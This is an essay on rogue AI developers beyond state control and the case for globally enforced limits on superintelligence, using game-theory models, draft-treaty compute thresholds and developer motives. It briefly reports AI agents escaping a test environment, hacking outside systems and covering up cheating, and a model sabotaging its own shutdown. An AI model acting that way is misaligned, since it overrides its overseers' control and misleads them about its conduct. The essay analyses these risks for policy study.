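# Rogue AI developers outside state control and the case for global enforcement

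## What makes an AI developer rogue, and what state control means

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Some researchers believe this work could end in catastrophe and want governments to agree on limits, such as a ban on training models above a certain size until someone knows how to make them safe. But treaties bind states, and the people who build AI mostly work for private firms. A developer could ignore the limits, and its government might fail to stop it. Proponents of global enforcement therefore argue that limits on dangerous AI must apply to every developer, including those whose governments never agreed to them.

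Suppose that Washington and Beijing sign such an agreement, halt their largest projects and let each other's inspectors in, but a third group, with its computers in neither country, keeps building. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how long others would take to catch up after a pause. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". These figures are rough, and the draft leaves open who that actor would be and how far the leading developers of 2025 were from anything catastrophic.

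No agreement of this kind exists. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites the US Treasury Secretary as saying that Presidents Trump and Xi, when they met in China that November, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this commitment, which would limit how armies use AI but not what anyone may build.

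### Rogue developers and their host states

A rogue developer is a person, firm or group that builds, or tries to build, AI that an agreement among states forbids, without the consent of a state that could stop it. As long as no such agreement exists, today's AI companies cannot be rogue in this sense, however reckless someone may think them. Defection means doing what the agreement forbids, whether or not one has signed it, so a firm in a country that stayed out can defect too. Motive doesn't matter either. In their draft, Scher and colleagues similarly count anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the stated purpose.

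Other writers use "rogue" more loosely. The same draft treaty refers to a "rogue actor" without defining the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "rogue actors" for people who could cause a catastrophe once AI systems skilled at hacking and virology become widely available, so the term describes users of AI more than its developers.

Every developer has people and machines somewhere, and the state where they are located is its host state. A developer can have several host states. It is outside state control when its host state lacks the knowledge, power or will to stop it.

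A government that lacks the knowledge has not found the project. The developer may be hiding it, or may not itself know what its systems are doing. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI's AI agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC, the US stock market regulator, in mid-2026 without the company noticing. A regulator relying on the company's reports would have missed the intrusion too.

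A government may know what a developer is doing but lack the power to stop it, perhaps because no law covers the case, its police do not control that part of the country, or most of the project is abroad. A government with both knowledge and power may still choose not to act, because the developer brings investment or because ministers think the danger is exaggerated. These failures need largely different remedies. Intelligence about a hidden data centre helps only if the government is willing to act on it, and diplomatic pressure does not help a government that cannot find the data centre.

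The draft treaty relies on host states. Each party agrees to prohibit and prevent forbidden work within its own borders, and the nonproliferation measures mainly target states that have not joined. Scher and colleagues give two examples of who might defeat the agreement: countries outside it and secret state-backed projects within member states. They do not list a private developer whose host state has lost control of it, although their enforcement measures would presumably apply to one.

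### Rogue states, criminals and disobedient software

A rogue state defects as a matter of government policy. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a country whose leaders do not grasp the danger. It argues that the great powers should announce that they will treat any attempt at superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and should use force if the announcement fails. It cites North Korea as an encouraging example, because the country built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them against its enemies. This argument applies to people who have a country to lose. A rogue developer may have no territory and no public address, in which case the warning can only go to its host state, if anyone knows which state that is.

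When a government funds, licenses or orders forbidden work, it has consented to that work, and the defector is the state. A developer counts as rogue if its government merely leaves it alone, because the government has not consented in that sense. A haven, meaning a host state that attracts developers by not applying the limits others apply, falls roughly between these cases. It might take a developer's taxes, sell it cheap electricity and say nothing, and fair-minded observers could disagree about whether the state has defected or the developer is rogue.

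Criminals who misuse a finished model are a separate problem with its own literature. *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In it, Chan describes what a terrorist or a gang could do with models that anyone can use for a few hundred dollars, such as running cyberattacks in parallel or getting expert help with a pathogen. He proposes that the two countries agree on guardrails for what models will answer, share information about known offenders and set up a hotline. Guardrails work because the company that made the model wants them to, and a rogue developer can leave them out. The two problems are still connected, since a rogue developer that gave its model away would be supplying the criminals Chan describes. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, observes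 that companies and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use, and concludes that commitments between states are not enough.

People also call AI systems rogue when they exceed what their developers authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Burg and Jekielek (2026), in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that at least 700 joined the attack. They add that OpenAI had set the agents an impossible task and relaxed some of its usual safety protocols. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts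 that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Either way, losing control of its software does not make a developer rogue. OpenAI was still an identifiable company, answerable for the agents and subject to a government's orders.

### What frontier training takes

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date. Reaching it takes specialised chips, a lot of electricity, skilled people and money.

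Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Training compute is the total number used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware capacity is usually measured against the H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia that performs up to 990 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. A cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents has the capacity of a thousand of these chips.

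The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the prohibited level, and longer in practice because real clusters never run at full speed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The same sixteen chips would need eight years at full speed to do that, which is why frontier developers use thousands.

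Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small business could afford the permitted cluster, but not a frontier model. The 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the cost of training even the latest freely published models above $100 million. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They would look for unregistered chips partly by monitoring electricity consumption. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is more pessimistic, and writes in his reply to Chan that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control more straightforward. That is true of a laptop on which someone misuses a chatbot, but a hall full of AI chips is much easier to find because of the power and cooling it needs.

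Most leading companies keep their models' weights, or parameters, secret and give customers access over the internet. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them, so that anyone with the necessary hardware can run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall the published weights or stop others from removing the safeguards.

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and definitions vary. Hendrycks and colleagues say "nearly all" tasks, while the articles of the draft treaty use an operational test of whether the system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. US officials have recently made the term less clear by using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of any kind. The September dialogue is named after that usage, so its name alone does not imply that the two governments were discussing AI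 smarter than people.

### The order to Anthropic

Today's leading AI companies are private and rich, and some quarrel with their governments, but that isn't enough to put them outside state control. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in 2026. It had refused to sell its models to the Pentagon "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the models, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March.

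At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5's users from its hacking abilities. Anthropic thought the flaw was narrow and the order unjustified, but it complied by switching off both models for all customers the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes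 the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. It kept the right to reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after only a request.

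So the United States has considerable power over its largest AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Once the government ordered the withdrawal, Anthropic complied within hours.

But the order restricted who could use two finished models. It did not stop any training run, and Anthropic kept its weights, chips and staff. The government also did not have to find anything, since Fable 5 was on public sale. Anthropic had a strong reason to obey, because it had just filed to list its shares and openly defying the government would have frightened investors. A developer without customers or shareholders has less to lose. If the models' weights had been open, Anthropic could not have cut off access, because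 the copies would have been on other people's machines. One security researcher whom Kahn quotes made the related point that American attempts in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption software generally failed.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". No European government had that power. Other states can control Anthropic only through its host state, so they depend on that state's willingness to act as much as on its power. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose sanctions. The US government still had the power it had used to shut down two models in June, but chose not to use it.

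### Four developers

Four imaginary developers will serve as test cases, and they differ mainly in what keeps the host state from stopping them.

Case (a) is a large company in a signatory state. It has the necessary chips, power supply, staff and money, and its government could treat it as Washington treated Anthropic. To go rogue, it would have to deceive that government, for example by secretly training a model on chips that inspectors believe are serving customers, or the government would have to have become lax in monitoring it.

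Case (b) is a start-up that moves to a haven. When the limits come in, a few dozen researchers leave the leading companies, find investors, and set up in a state that has not joined the agreement. The host state knows about them and could quickly close them down, but it prefers to have them there. Their weak point is the supply of chips, which signatories could refuse to sell them.

Case (c) is a volunteer network spread over many countries, whose members pool their hardware over the internet and publish the weights of the models they train. It may work entirely in public. Each host state can stop only the members on its own soil, and the rest can carry on. For now such networks are small. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and even that run used dedicated AI chips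 in different places.

Case (d) is a secret group with an ideological aim, perhaps because its members believe superintelligence should exist whatever the consequences. Its host state may be a willing signatory with capable police and still not know the group exists. Under the draft treaty's limits, the group could openly own sixteen H100s. It would have to hide anything larger from people who track chip sales and electricity use, and it would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists whom the same governments would be interviewing.

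## Why states might prefer restraint, and how one outsider can undo it

Stopping any of these four developers would take governments that want to stop them. Proponents of global enforcement think that well-informed governments would want to, for selfish reasons. Their argument has four steps:

1. States want to survive.
2. A superintelligence that nobody can control threatens every state, including the one where it was built.
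3. A state that understands this prefers that nobody builds one.
4. It will hold back only if it expects others to hold back too.

Yudkowsky and Soares make most of this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that governments sometimes go to the brink of war but don't pursue their own destruction. A government that understood how far everyone is from controlling a superintelligence would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for its own people, even if it didn't care about foreigners or future generations.

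Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who expect some country to break a ban are imagining leaders who misunderstand the threat. Such a leader might believe that AI has a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and decide to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the true odds are far worse, but they still want monitoring and enforcement in case some government disagrees.

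A government may want everyone to hold back and still lack a reason to do so itself. By holding back, it gives up whatever racing might have brought, and its citizens may die anyway if someone else builds an uncontrollable superintelligence. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the usual defence of racing as the claim that if we don't build it, they will. Someone who doesn't want superintelligence at all can still believe this.

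### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance problem

Suppose two states must each choose between racing and holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Promises don't help much, because each side gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

In an assurance problem, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

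Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a contest between the United States and China would be an assurance problem, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from racing advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. On those assumptions, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would endanger the state that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge enormous power over their own country. Informed states should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

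Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text.) Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Restraint is the better choice when *q* is above one ninth, so a state could hold back even if it thought the rival would probably cheat. The exact fraction means little because the payoffs are invented, but it shows why Katzke and Futerman think verification, or checking that parties comply, could be far from perfect. The two sides need less trust when a race looks much worse than mutual restraint.

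Whether the race has this structure depends on how the danger compares with the prize. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this for two countries developing AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. Each country can proceed at a baseline pace or rush. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*, and if either country rushes, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of winning, while a slower country facing a rusher wins with a smaller probability, *x*. Rushing alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain exceeds *c*, but mutual caution is stable if *c* is larger.

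Suppose that winning is worth 10 more than losing and that the slower country wins 30% of the time. Rushing alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, a gain worth 2. If rushing also does harm worth 1 to each country, that won't deter either of them, but harm worth 3 will, provided that each trusts the other to hold back.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly succeed, so their model compares a careful race with a reckless one and cannot represent a ban. It still helps explain why one outsider matters so much. Both countries incur *c* in full as soon as anyone rushes, and a second rusher does not increase it. If an outsider were certain to rush, each country would face the danger whatever it did, and only the prize would influence its choice.

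### How much outside risk a deal can bear

Katzke and Futerman consider two players, both states, and mention non-state actors only in a footnote about malicious use. They think a treaty would need little enforcement, because neither state would want to defect if it trusted the other even a little. But the United States and China could trust each other completely and still worry about a start-up in a country that doesn't restrict it.

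As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose restraint is worth 10 to a state if nobody builds superintelligence and 0 if someone does. Racing is worth 4, averaged over the chances of winning and of disaster. If an outsider builds superintelligence with probability *r*, restraint is worth 10(1 − *r*) on average, which is more than racing only when *r* is below 0.6.

If there is also a 30% chance that the rival state cheats, independently of what the outsider does, restraint is worth 10 × 0.7 × (1 − *r*), and the highest *r* at which it is still better than racing falls to about 0.43. If the rival is sure to comply, but the state comes to see racing as nearly hopeless, worth only 0.1, restraint is better up to *r* = 0.99.

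| Value of racing | Highest *r* at which restraint pays, rival sure to comply | The same, with a 30% chance that the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

So the possibility of an outsider can break a deal, though less easily when states think racing is more dangerous. The outsider need not build anything, or even exist, because each government acts on its own estimate of *r*. Each government also has to guess the other's estimate. If Beijing believes Washington puts *r* at 0.7, it will expect Washington to race, and may race itself even if its own estimate is 0.1.

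Outsiders can pose a large combined risk even if each is unlikely to succeed. If ten independent groups each have an 8% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 57%. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse, in which many actors can each take a dangerous step alone and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey reflects intentions more than abilities, but it suggests that an agreement between two governments would leave out many people who want to build human-level AI.

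The risk also accumulates with time. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough to prepare for it. If the chance that some outsider succeeds were only 1% a year, it would reach 55% over eighty years. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would raise the yearly risk.

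The example depends on the generous assumption that racing stays worth 4 even if the outsider builds superintelligence. This makes sense if a racing state might first build a system it can control, or could use its own AI to defeat the outsider's. But if the outsider's superintelligence would kill everyone regardless, racing is also worth nothing when the outsider builds it. Restraint is then worth 10(1 − *r*) and racing 4(1 − *r*), so restraint is better for any *r* below 1.

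A government that fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view would therefore have no reason to race just because an outsider might, but it would have strong reason to stop the outsider. If *r* = 0.9 and racing is worth 0.1, the two states keep their agreement, but it fails to save them nine times out of ten. Outsiders threaten the agreement itself if governments think the race is winnable, and otherwise they still threaten the people it should protect. Lowering *r* helps in both cases, and penalties or rewards for developers are among the ways to do it.

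Rival states may be able to cooperate on limiting the spread of AI even when they agree about little else. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to cover dangers that build up over time, including the spread of the technology, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

### Whether governments judge the danger this way

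A government that cares about survival and reasons well may still race if it thinks it can probably control superintelligence and fears that others will build it first. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. It will then build, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% risk. It would do the same if it feared a rogue developer as much as it fears China.

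Many experts are much more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that median forecasts of the probability of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the same figure to a government that doesn't understand the threat. If a government trusted the median forecast, their claim that nobody would want to race would be much weaker.

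Restraint could still be rational at lower odds if the catastrophe is bad enough. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm relative to the value of a safe victory. Their formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where even a small lead counts for a lot. Both states race if the harm is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face an assurance problem, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced.

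Extinction is plausibly more than nine times as bad as victory is good. But the paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its model has only two players, which the authors justify by the concentration of computing power and talent. They expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, but haven't modelled this yet. They also accept that governments' beliefs about the danger matter more here than the danger itself.

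Some governments may value dominance, or fear being dominated, enough to accept a large risk. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Such officials see independence as part of national survival, so they would count living under a rival's rule as a defeat, even if everyone survived.

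States might gain less from winning an AI race than they think. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI won't let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a state could survive coming second and would have less reason to gamble on coming first. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may still race or attack.

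### The case against trusting China

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing could not rely on each other at all. In their view, the two governments want incompatible world orders, and AI gives each the power to pursue its own. They expect American law to hold American companies to a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so an agreement that slows the leader would help China catch up.

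They consider verification "almost impossible" because AI has so many uses. The same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could detect. They also note that Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles while the other signatories knew and did little, and that the Soviet Union often broke its arms control commitments. They want the United States to unilaterally deny chips and expertise to its adversaries and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

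If they are right, rogue developers hardly matter to the argument. In the worked example where racing is worth 4, a rival who cheats with probability above 0.6 is enough to make the deal fail, even without an outsider.

The best reply is that these critics are attacking a much broader agreement than Katzke and Futerman defend. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because its civilian and military uses are too alike and inspectors would have to look into too much of a country's economy and army. They think a superintelligence project is different because it would need enormous data centres, which other states could spot without inspectors on the ground, and because no economy would yet depend on the finished product. An agreement limited to such projects wouldn't require anyone to monitor everyday uses of AI, such as chatbots.

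This reply depends on such projects staying large and visible. Katzke and Futerman admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. They also rely on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into which technologies states can control. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable.

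Dodge and Hochberg's remedy is also hard to reconcile with their pessimism about verification. They say computing power can't be inspected or capped, yet they want to keep it from China. They describe how restricted Nvidia chips have leaked, for instance through an alleged fraud in Singapore and through cloud services, and they believe better policing would help. Better policing of chips would also help to verify a treaty.

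Their historical cases differ from this one in another respect. Germany's new weapons were a danger mainly to its neighbours, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger the cheater too. Beijing would have a reason to cheat only if it believed it could keep control. Dodge and Hochberg don't examine that possibility closely, although they cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They infer that controlling the spread of the most advanced AI is extremely important, and still recommend speed. (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that contains both this example and the argument about verification.)

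China's intentions are hard to establish from outside. Rendall and colleagues don't think it is obviously racing to superintelligence, since its public statements don't suggest it and neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a government that others suspect of cheating. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, President Xi used the 2025 meeting of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, to propose a world organisation that could set rules for AI. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write those rules in China's favour. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start racing if it becomes convinced that the Americans already are.

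### "Globalist regulation"

The American government's stated position is also a problem for the argument. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). A president with these views values racing at far more than 0.1, the level at which restraint becomes almost unshakeable.

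Trump, however, uses "SI" to mean any AI, and he was rejecting controls on a whole industry. In the published remarks, he doesn't discuss a narrow limit on systems that nobody can control. He also said that "we have to be very careful" with the bad elements. His administration does make international commitments on AI when it leads them. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that, four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

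That leaves some room for a narrow agreement, but it is weak evidence that Washington wants one, because the declaration is about protecting the technology.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have grown more worried, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the AI safety institutes founded soon afterwards. That trend has since weakened in the United States. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Dodge and Hochberg.

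Positions can change again, because politicians within a state disagree. Days after Trump's speech, according to VOA, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing elections every four years may act against the country's long-term interest. Even if one administration signed an agreement out of fear for the country's survival, the next might judge the danger differently.

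## Why some developers may not want what states want

A state has a lot to lose, including territory it can't move and a population whose work and taxes keep it going. Its leaders usually expect the country to outlast them, and they have rivals who can punish them. The case for restraint in Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It relies on leaders' fear of losing their country, their own lives and their children's lives.

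A start-up of thirty people may have only one of these things, the wish to live. It rents its offices and can dissolve and start again elsewhere, and a foreign government has few ways to hurt it without help from its host state. Its staff would die too if they built something that killed everyone, so they have the same reason as a government to avoid that outcome, but they may be much less likely to foresee it.

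A small developer consists of people who chose to join it, and anyone who thought the project suicidal would have left or never applied. A government that wants to build superintelligence needs the support of ministers, generals, scientists and perhaps voters, some of whom will object. The difference is one of degree, since dictators also surround themselves with people who agree with them. But there are only about 200 states and far more people who could try to start an AI project, so extreme opinions are more likely to appear among developers.

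### Four motives without malice

Five motives could lead a developer to defy limits that its own government accepts: the hope of an enormous profit, the belief that delay causes more deaths than it prevents, the belief that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, opposition to state control of computing, and the wish for mass death. People can act on the first four lawfully by writing, voting or lobbying, and having one of them is not evidence that a person intends to break the law.

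The commercial motive can be strong even when success is unlikely. Suppose investors put $200 million into a start-up that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in 2026. On average their stake is worth $9.65 billion, about 48 times what they paid. If the company fails, they lose the $200 million but normally no more, however much harm it has done to others.

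Limited liability doesn't protect anyone from extinction, but a founder may still accept that risk more readily than a government would. Yudkowsky and Soares think a reckless government might take a gamble that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. That government would have to share the resulting wealth among millions of citizens, and it is responsible for all their lives. A founder who took the same gamble could keep much of the wealth and, from a selfish point of view, would risk only their own life. The other eight billion people would bear the same risk without having agreed to it.

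Profit is a weaker motive once the product is illegal. A rogue developer can't list its shares or sell openly in signatory states, and its investors could lose everything in one police raid. The profit motive is strongest in a haven, as in case (b), the start-up that moves abroad. It could also persist among people who expect superintelligence to make its owner so powerful that the law no longer matters.

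Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, states the second view bluntly in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Fortune (2023) quotes. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that an AI could have prevented, had its development not been stopped, "a form of murder". *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) quotes his related claim that AI "can save lives — if we let it". Fortune's writer asks in reply whether anyone seriously wants to slow down AI in medicine, and raises the lives that AI might end. A limit on the largest training runs would leave smaller medical models alone, but it would also rule out any cure that only a larger model could find.

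Someone can accept much of Andreessen's premise and still favour a pause. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would save a tenth of them, a ten-year pause would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it loses if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause. A developer who puts the risk of extinction near zero will reject the pause, and so will one who thinks somebody else will build superintelligence during it. The disagreement is then mostly about the size of the risk and whether a pause would reduce it, and much less about how much human lives matter.

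The third motive, a belief that machines might deserve to inherit the world, is harder to counter with warnings about extinction. Some roboticists and philosophers have long described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. A person who believes this need not want anyone to die, and might picture a peaceful handover in which people have fewer children and machines gradually take over. But they may regard the end of humanity as acceptable, or even as progress, so the survival argument that persuades governments has little effect on them.

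Developers who hope AI will succeed humanity still have their own reasons to be careful. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) explains what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The usual example is a machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Most people who hope for a successor would consider that one worthless, so anyone who wants a worthy successor should want to know how to choose its goals before building it. Not everyone will reason that way, and some may trust that greater intelligence brings better values.

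People with the fourth motive distrust the authorities that would impose the limits. They may fear that a ban on private AI would leave the most powerful systems to governments and a few licensed companies. Supporters of restraint such as Katzke and Futerman also worry about concentrated power, but a person who fears a monopoly may instead want to publish the weights for everyone, as the volunteers in case (c) would.

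Nuclear weapons offer a parallel. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts how staff at an American magazine, The Progressive, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed the secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The staff knew that publishing might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb, but they judged that the benefit of open debate was greater. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too early to say whether the staff were wrong.

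One person can have several of these reasons. Axios finds both a faith in technology and an aversion to regulation in Andreessen's manifesto, and he also invests in technology for a living. A government that addressed only one of these reasons might still fail to persuade such a person.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the wish for mass death

Very few people want to kill everyone. Torres imagines a world in which every citizen can reach a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. To want human extinction, a person must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. That rules out most of the groups people usually worry about. Torres argues that neither North Korea nor al-Qaeda is suicidal in this sense, because both want to change humanity rather than destroy it. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group that they hope will survive them.

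Some people might pass the test. Torres speculates that the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school massacre would have pressed the button. Such people have so far lacked the means to do much more than local harm. The best-documented case of a group with apocalyptic aims, a lot of money and trained scientists is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

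Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he was predicting an apocalypse as early as 1985. He first taught that he and his followers would avert it, and later that it was inevitable and only they would survive. Finally, he decided that they should hasten it by attacking.

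In 1989 cult members killed a follower who wanted to leave, then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. The next year Asahara and 24 of his inner circle ran for parliament and all lost, with Asahara receiving about 1,700 of roughly 500,000 votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation probably changed the cult's goal from surviving the apocalypse to starting it.

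By then it was becoming rich. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts its net worth at about $4.3 million when the Tokyo government recognised it as a religion in 1989, and at more than $1 billion six years later. Recognition brought tax breaks and, in practice, near-immunity from official oversight. Followers handed over their savings and homes. The cult also ran noodle restaurants, sold bottles of Asahara's bathwater for $20, and took $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town. According to press reports cited by the Senate staff, its computer company paid a Taiwanese firm about $300 million for machines and parts. A company like that would be a very useful front for a secret AI developer buying chips, as in case (d).

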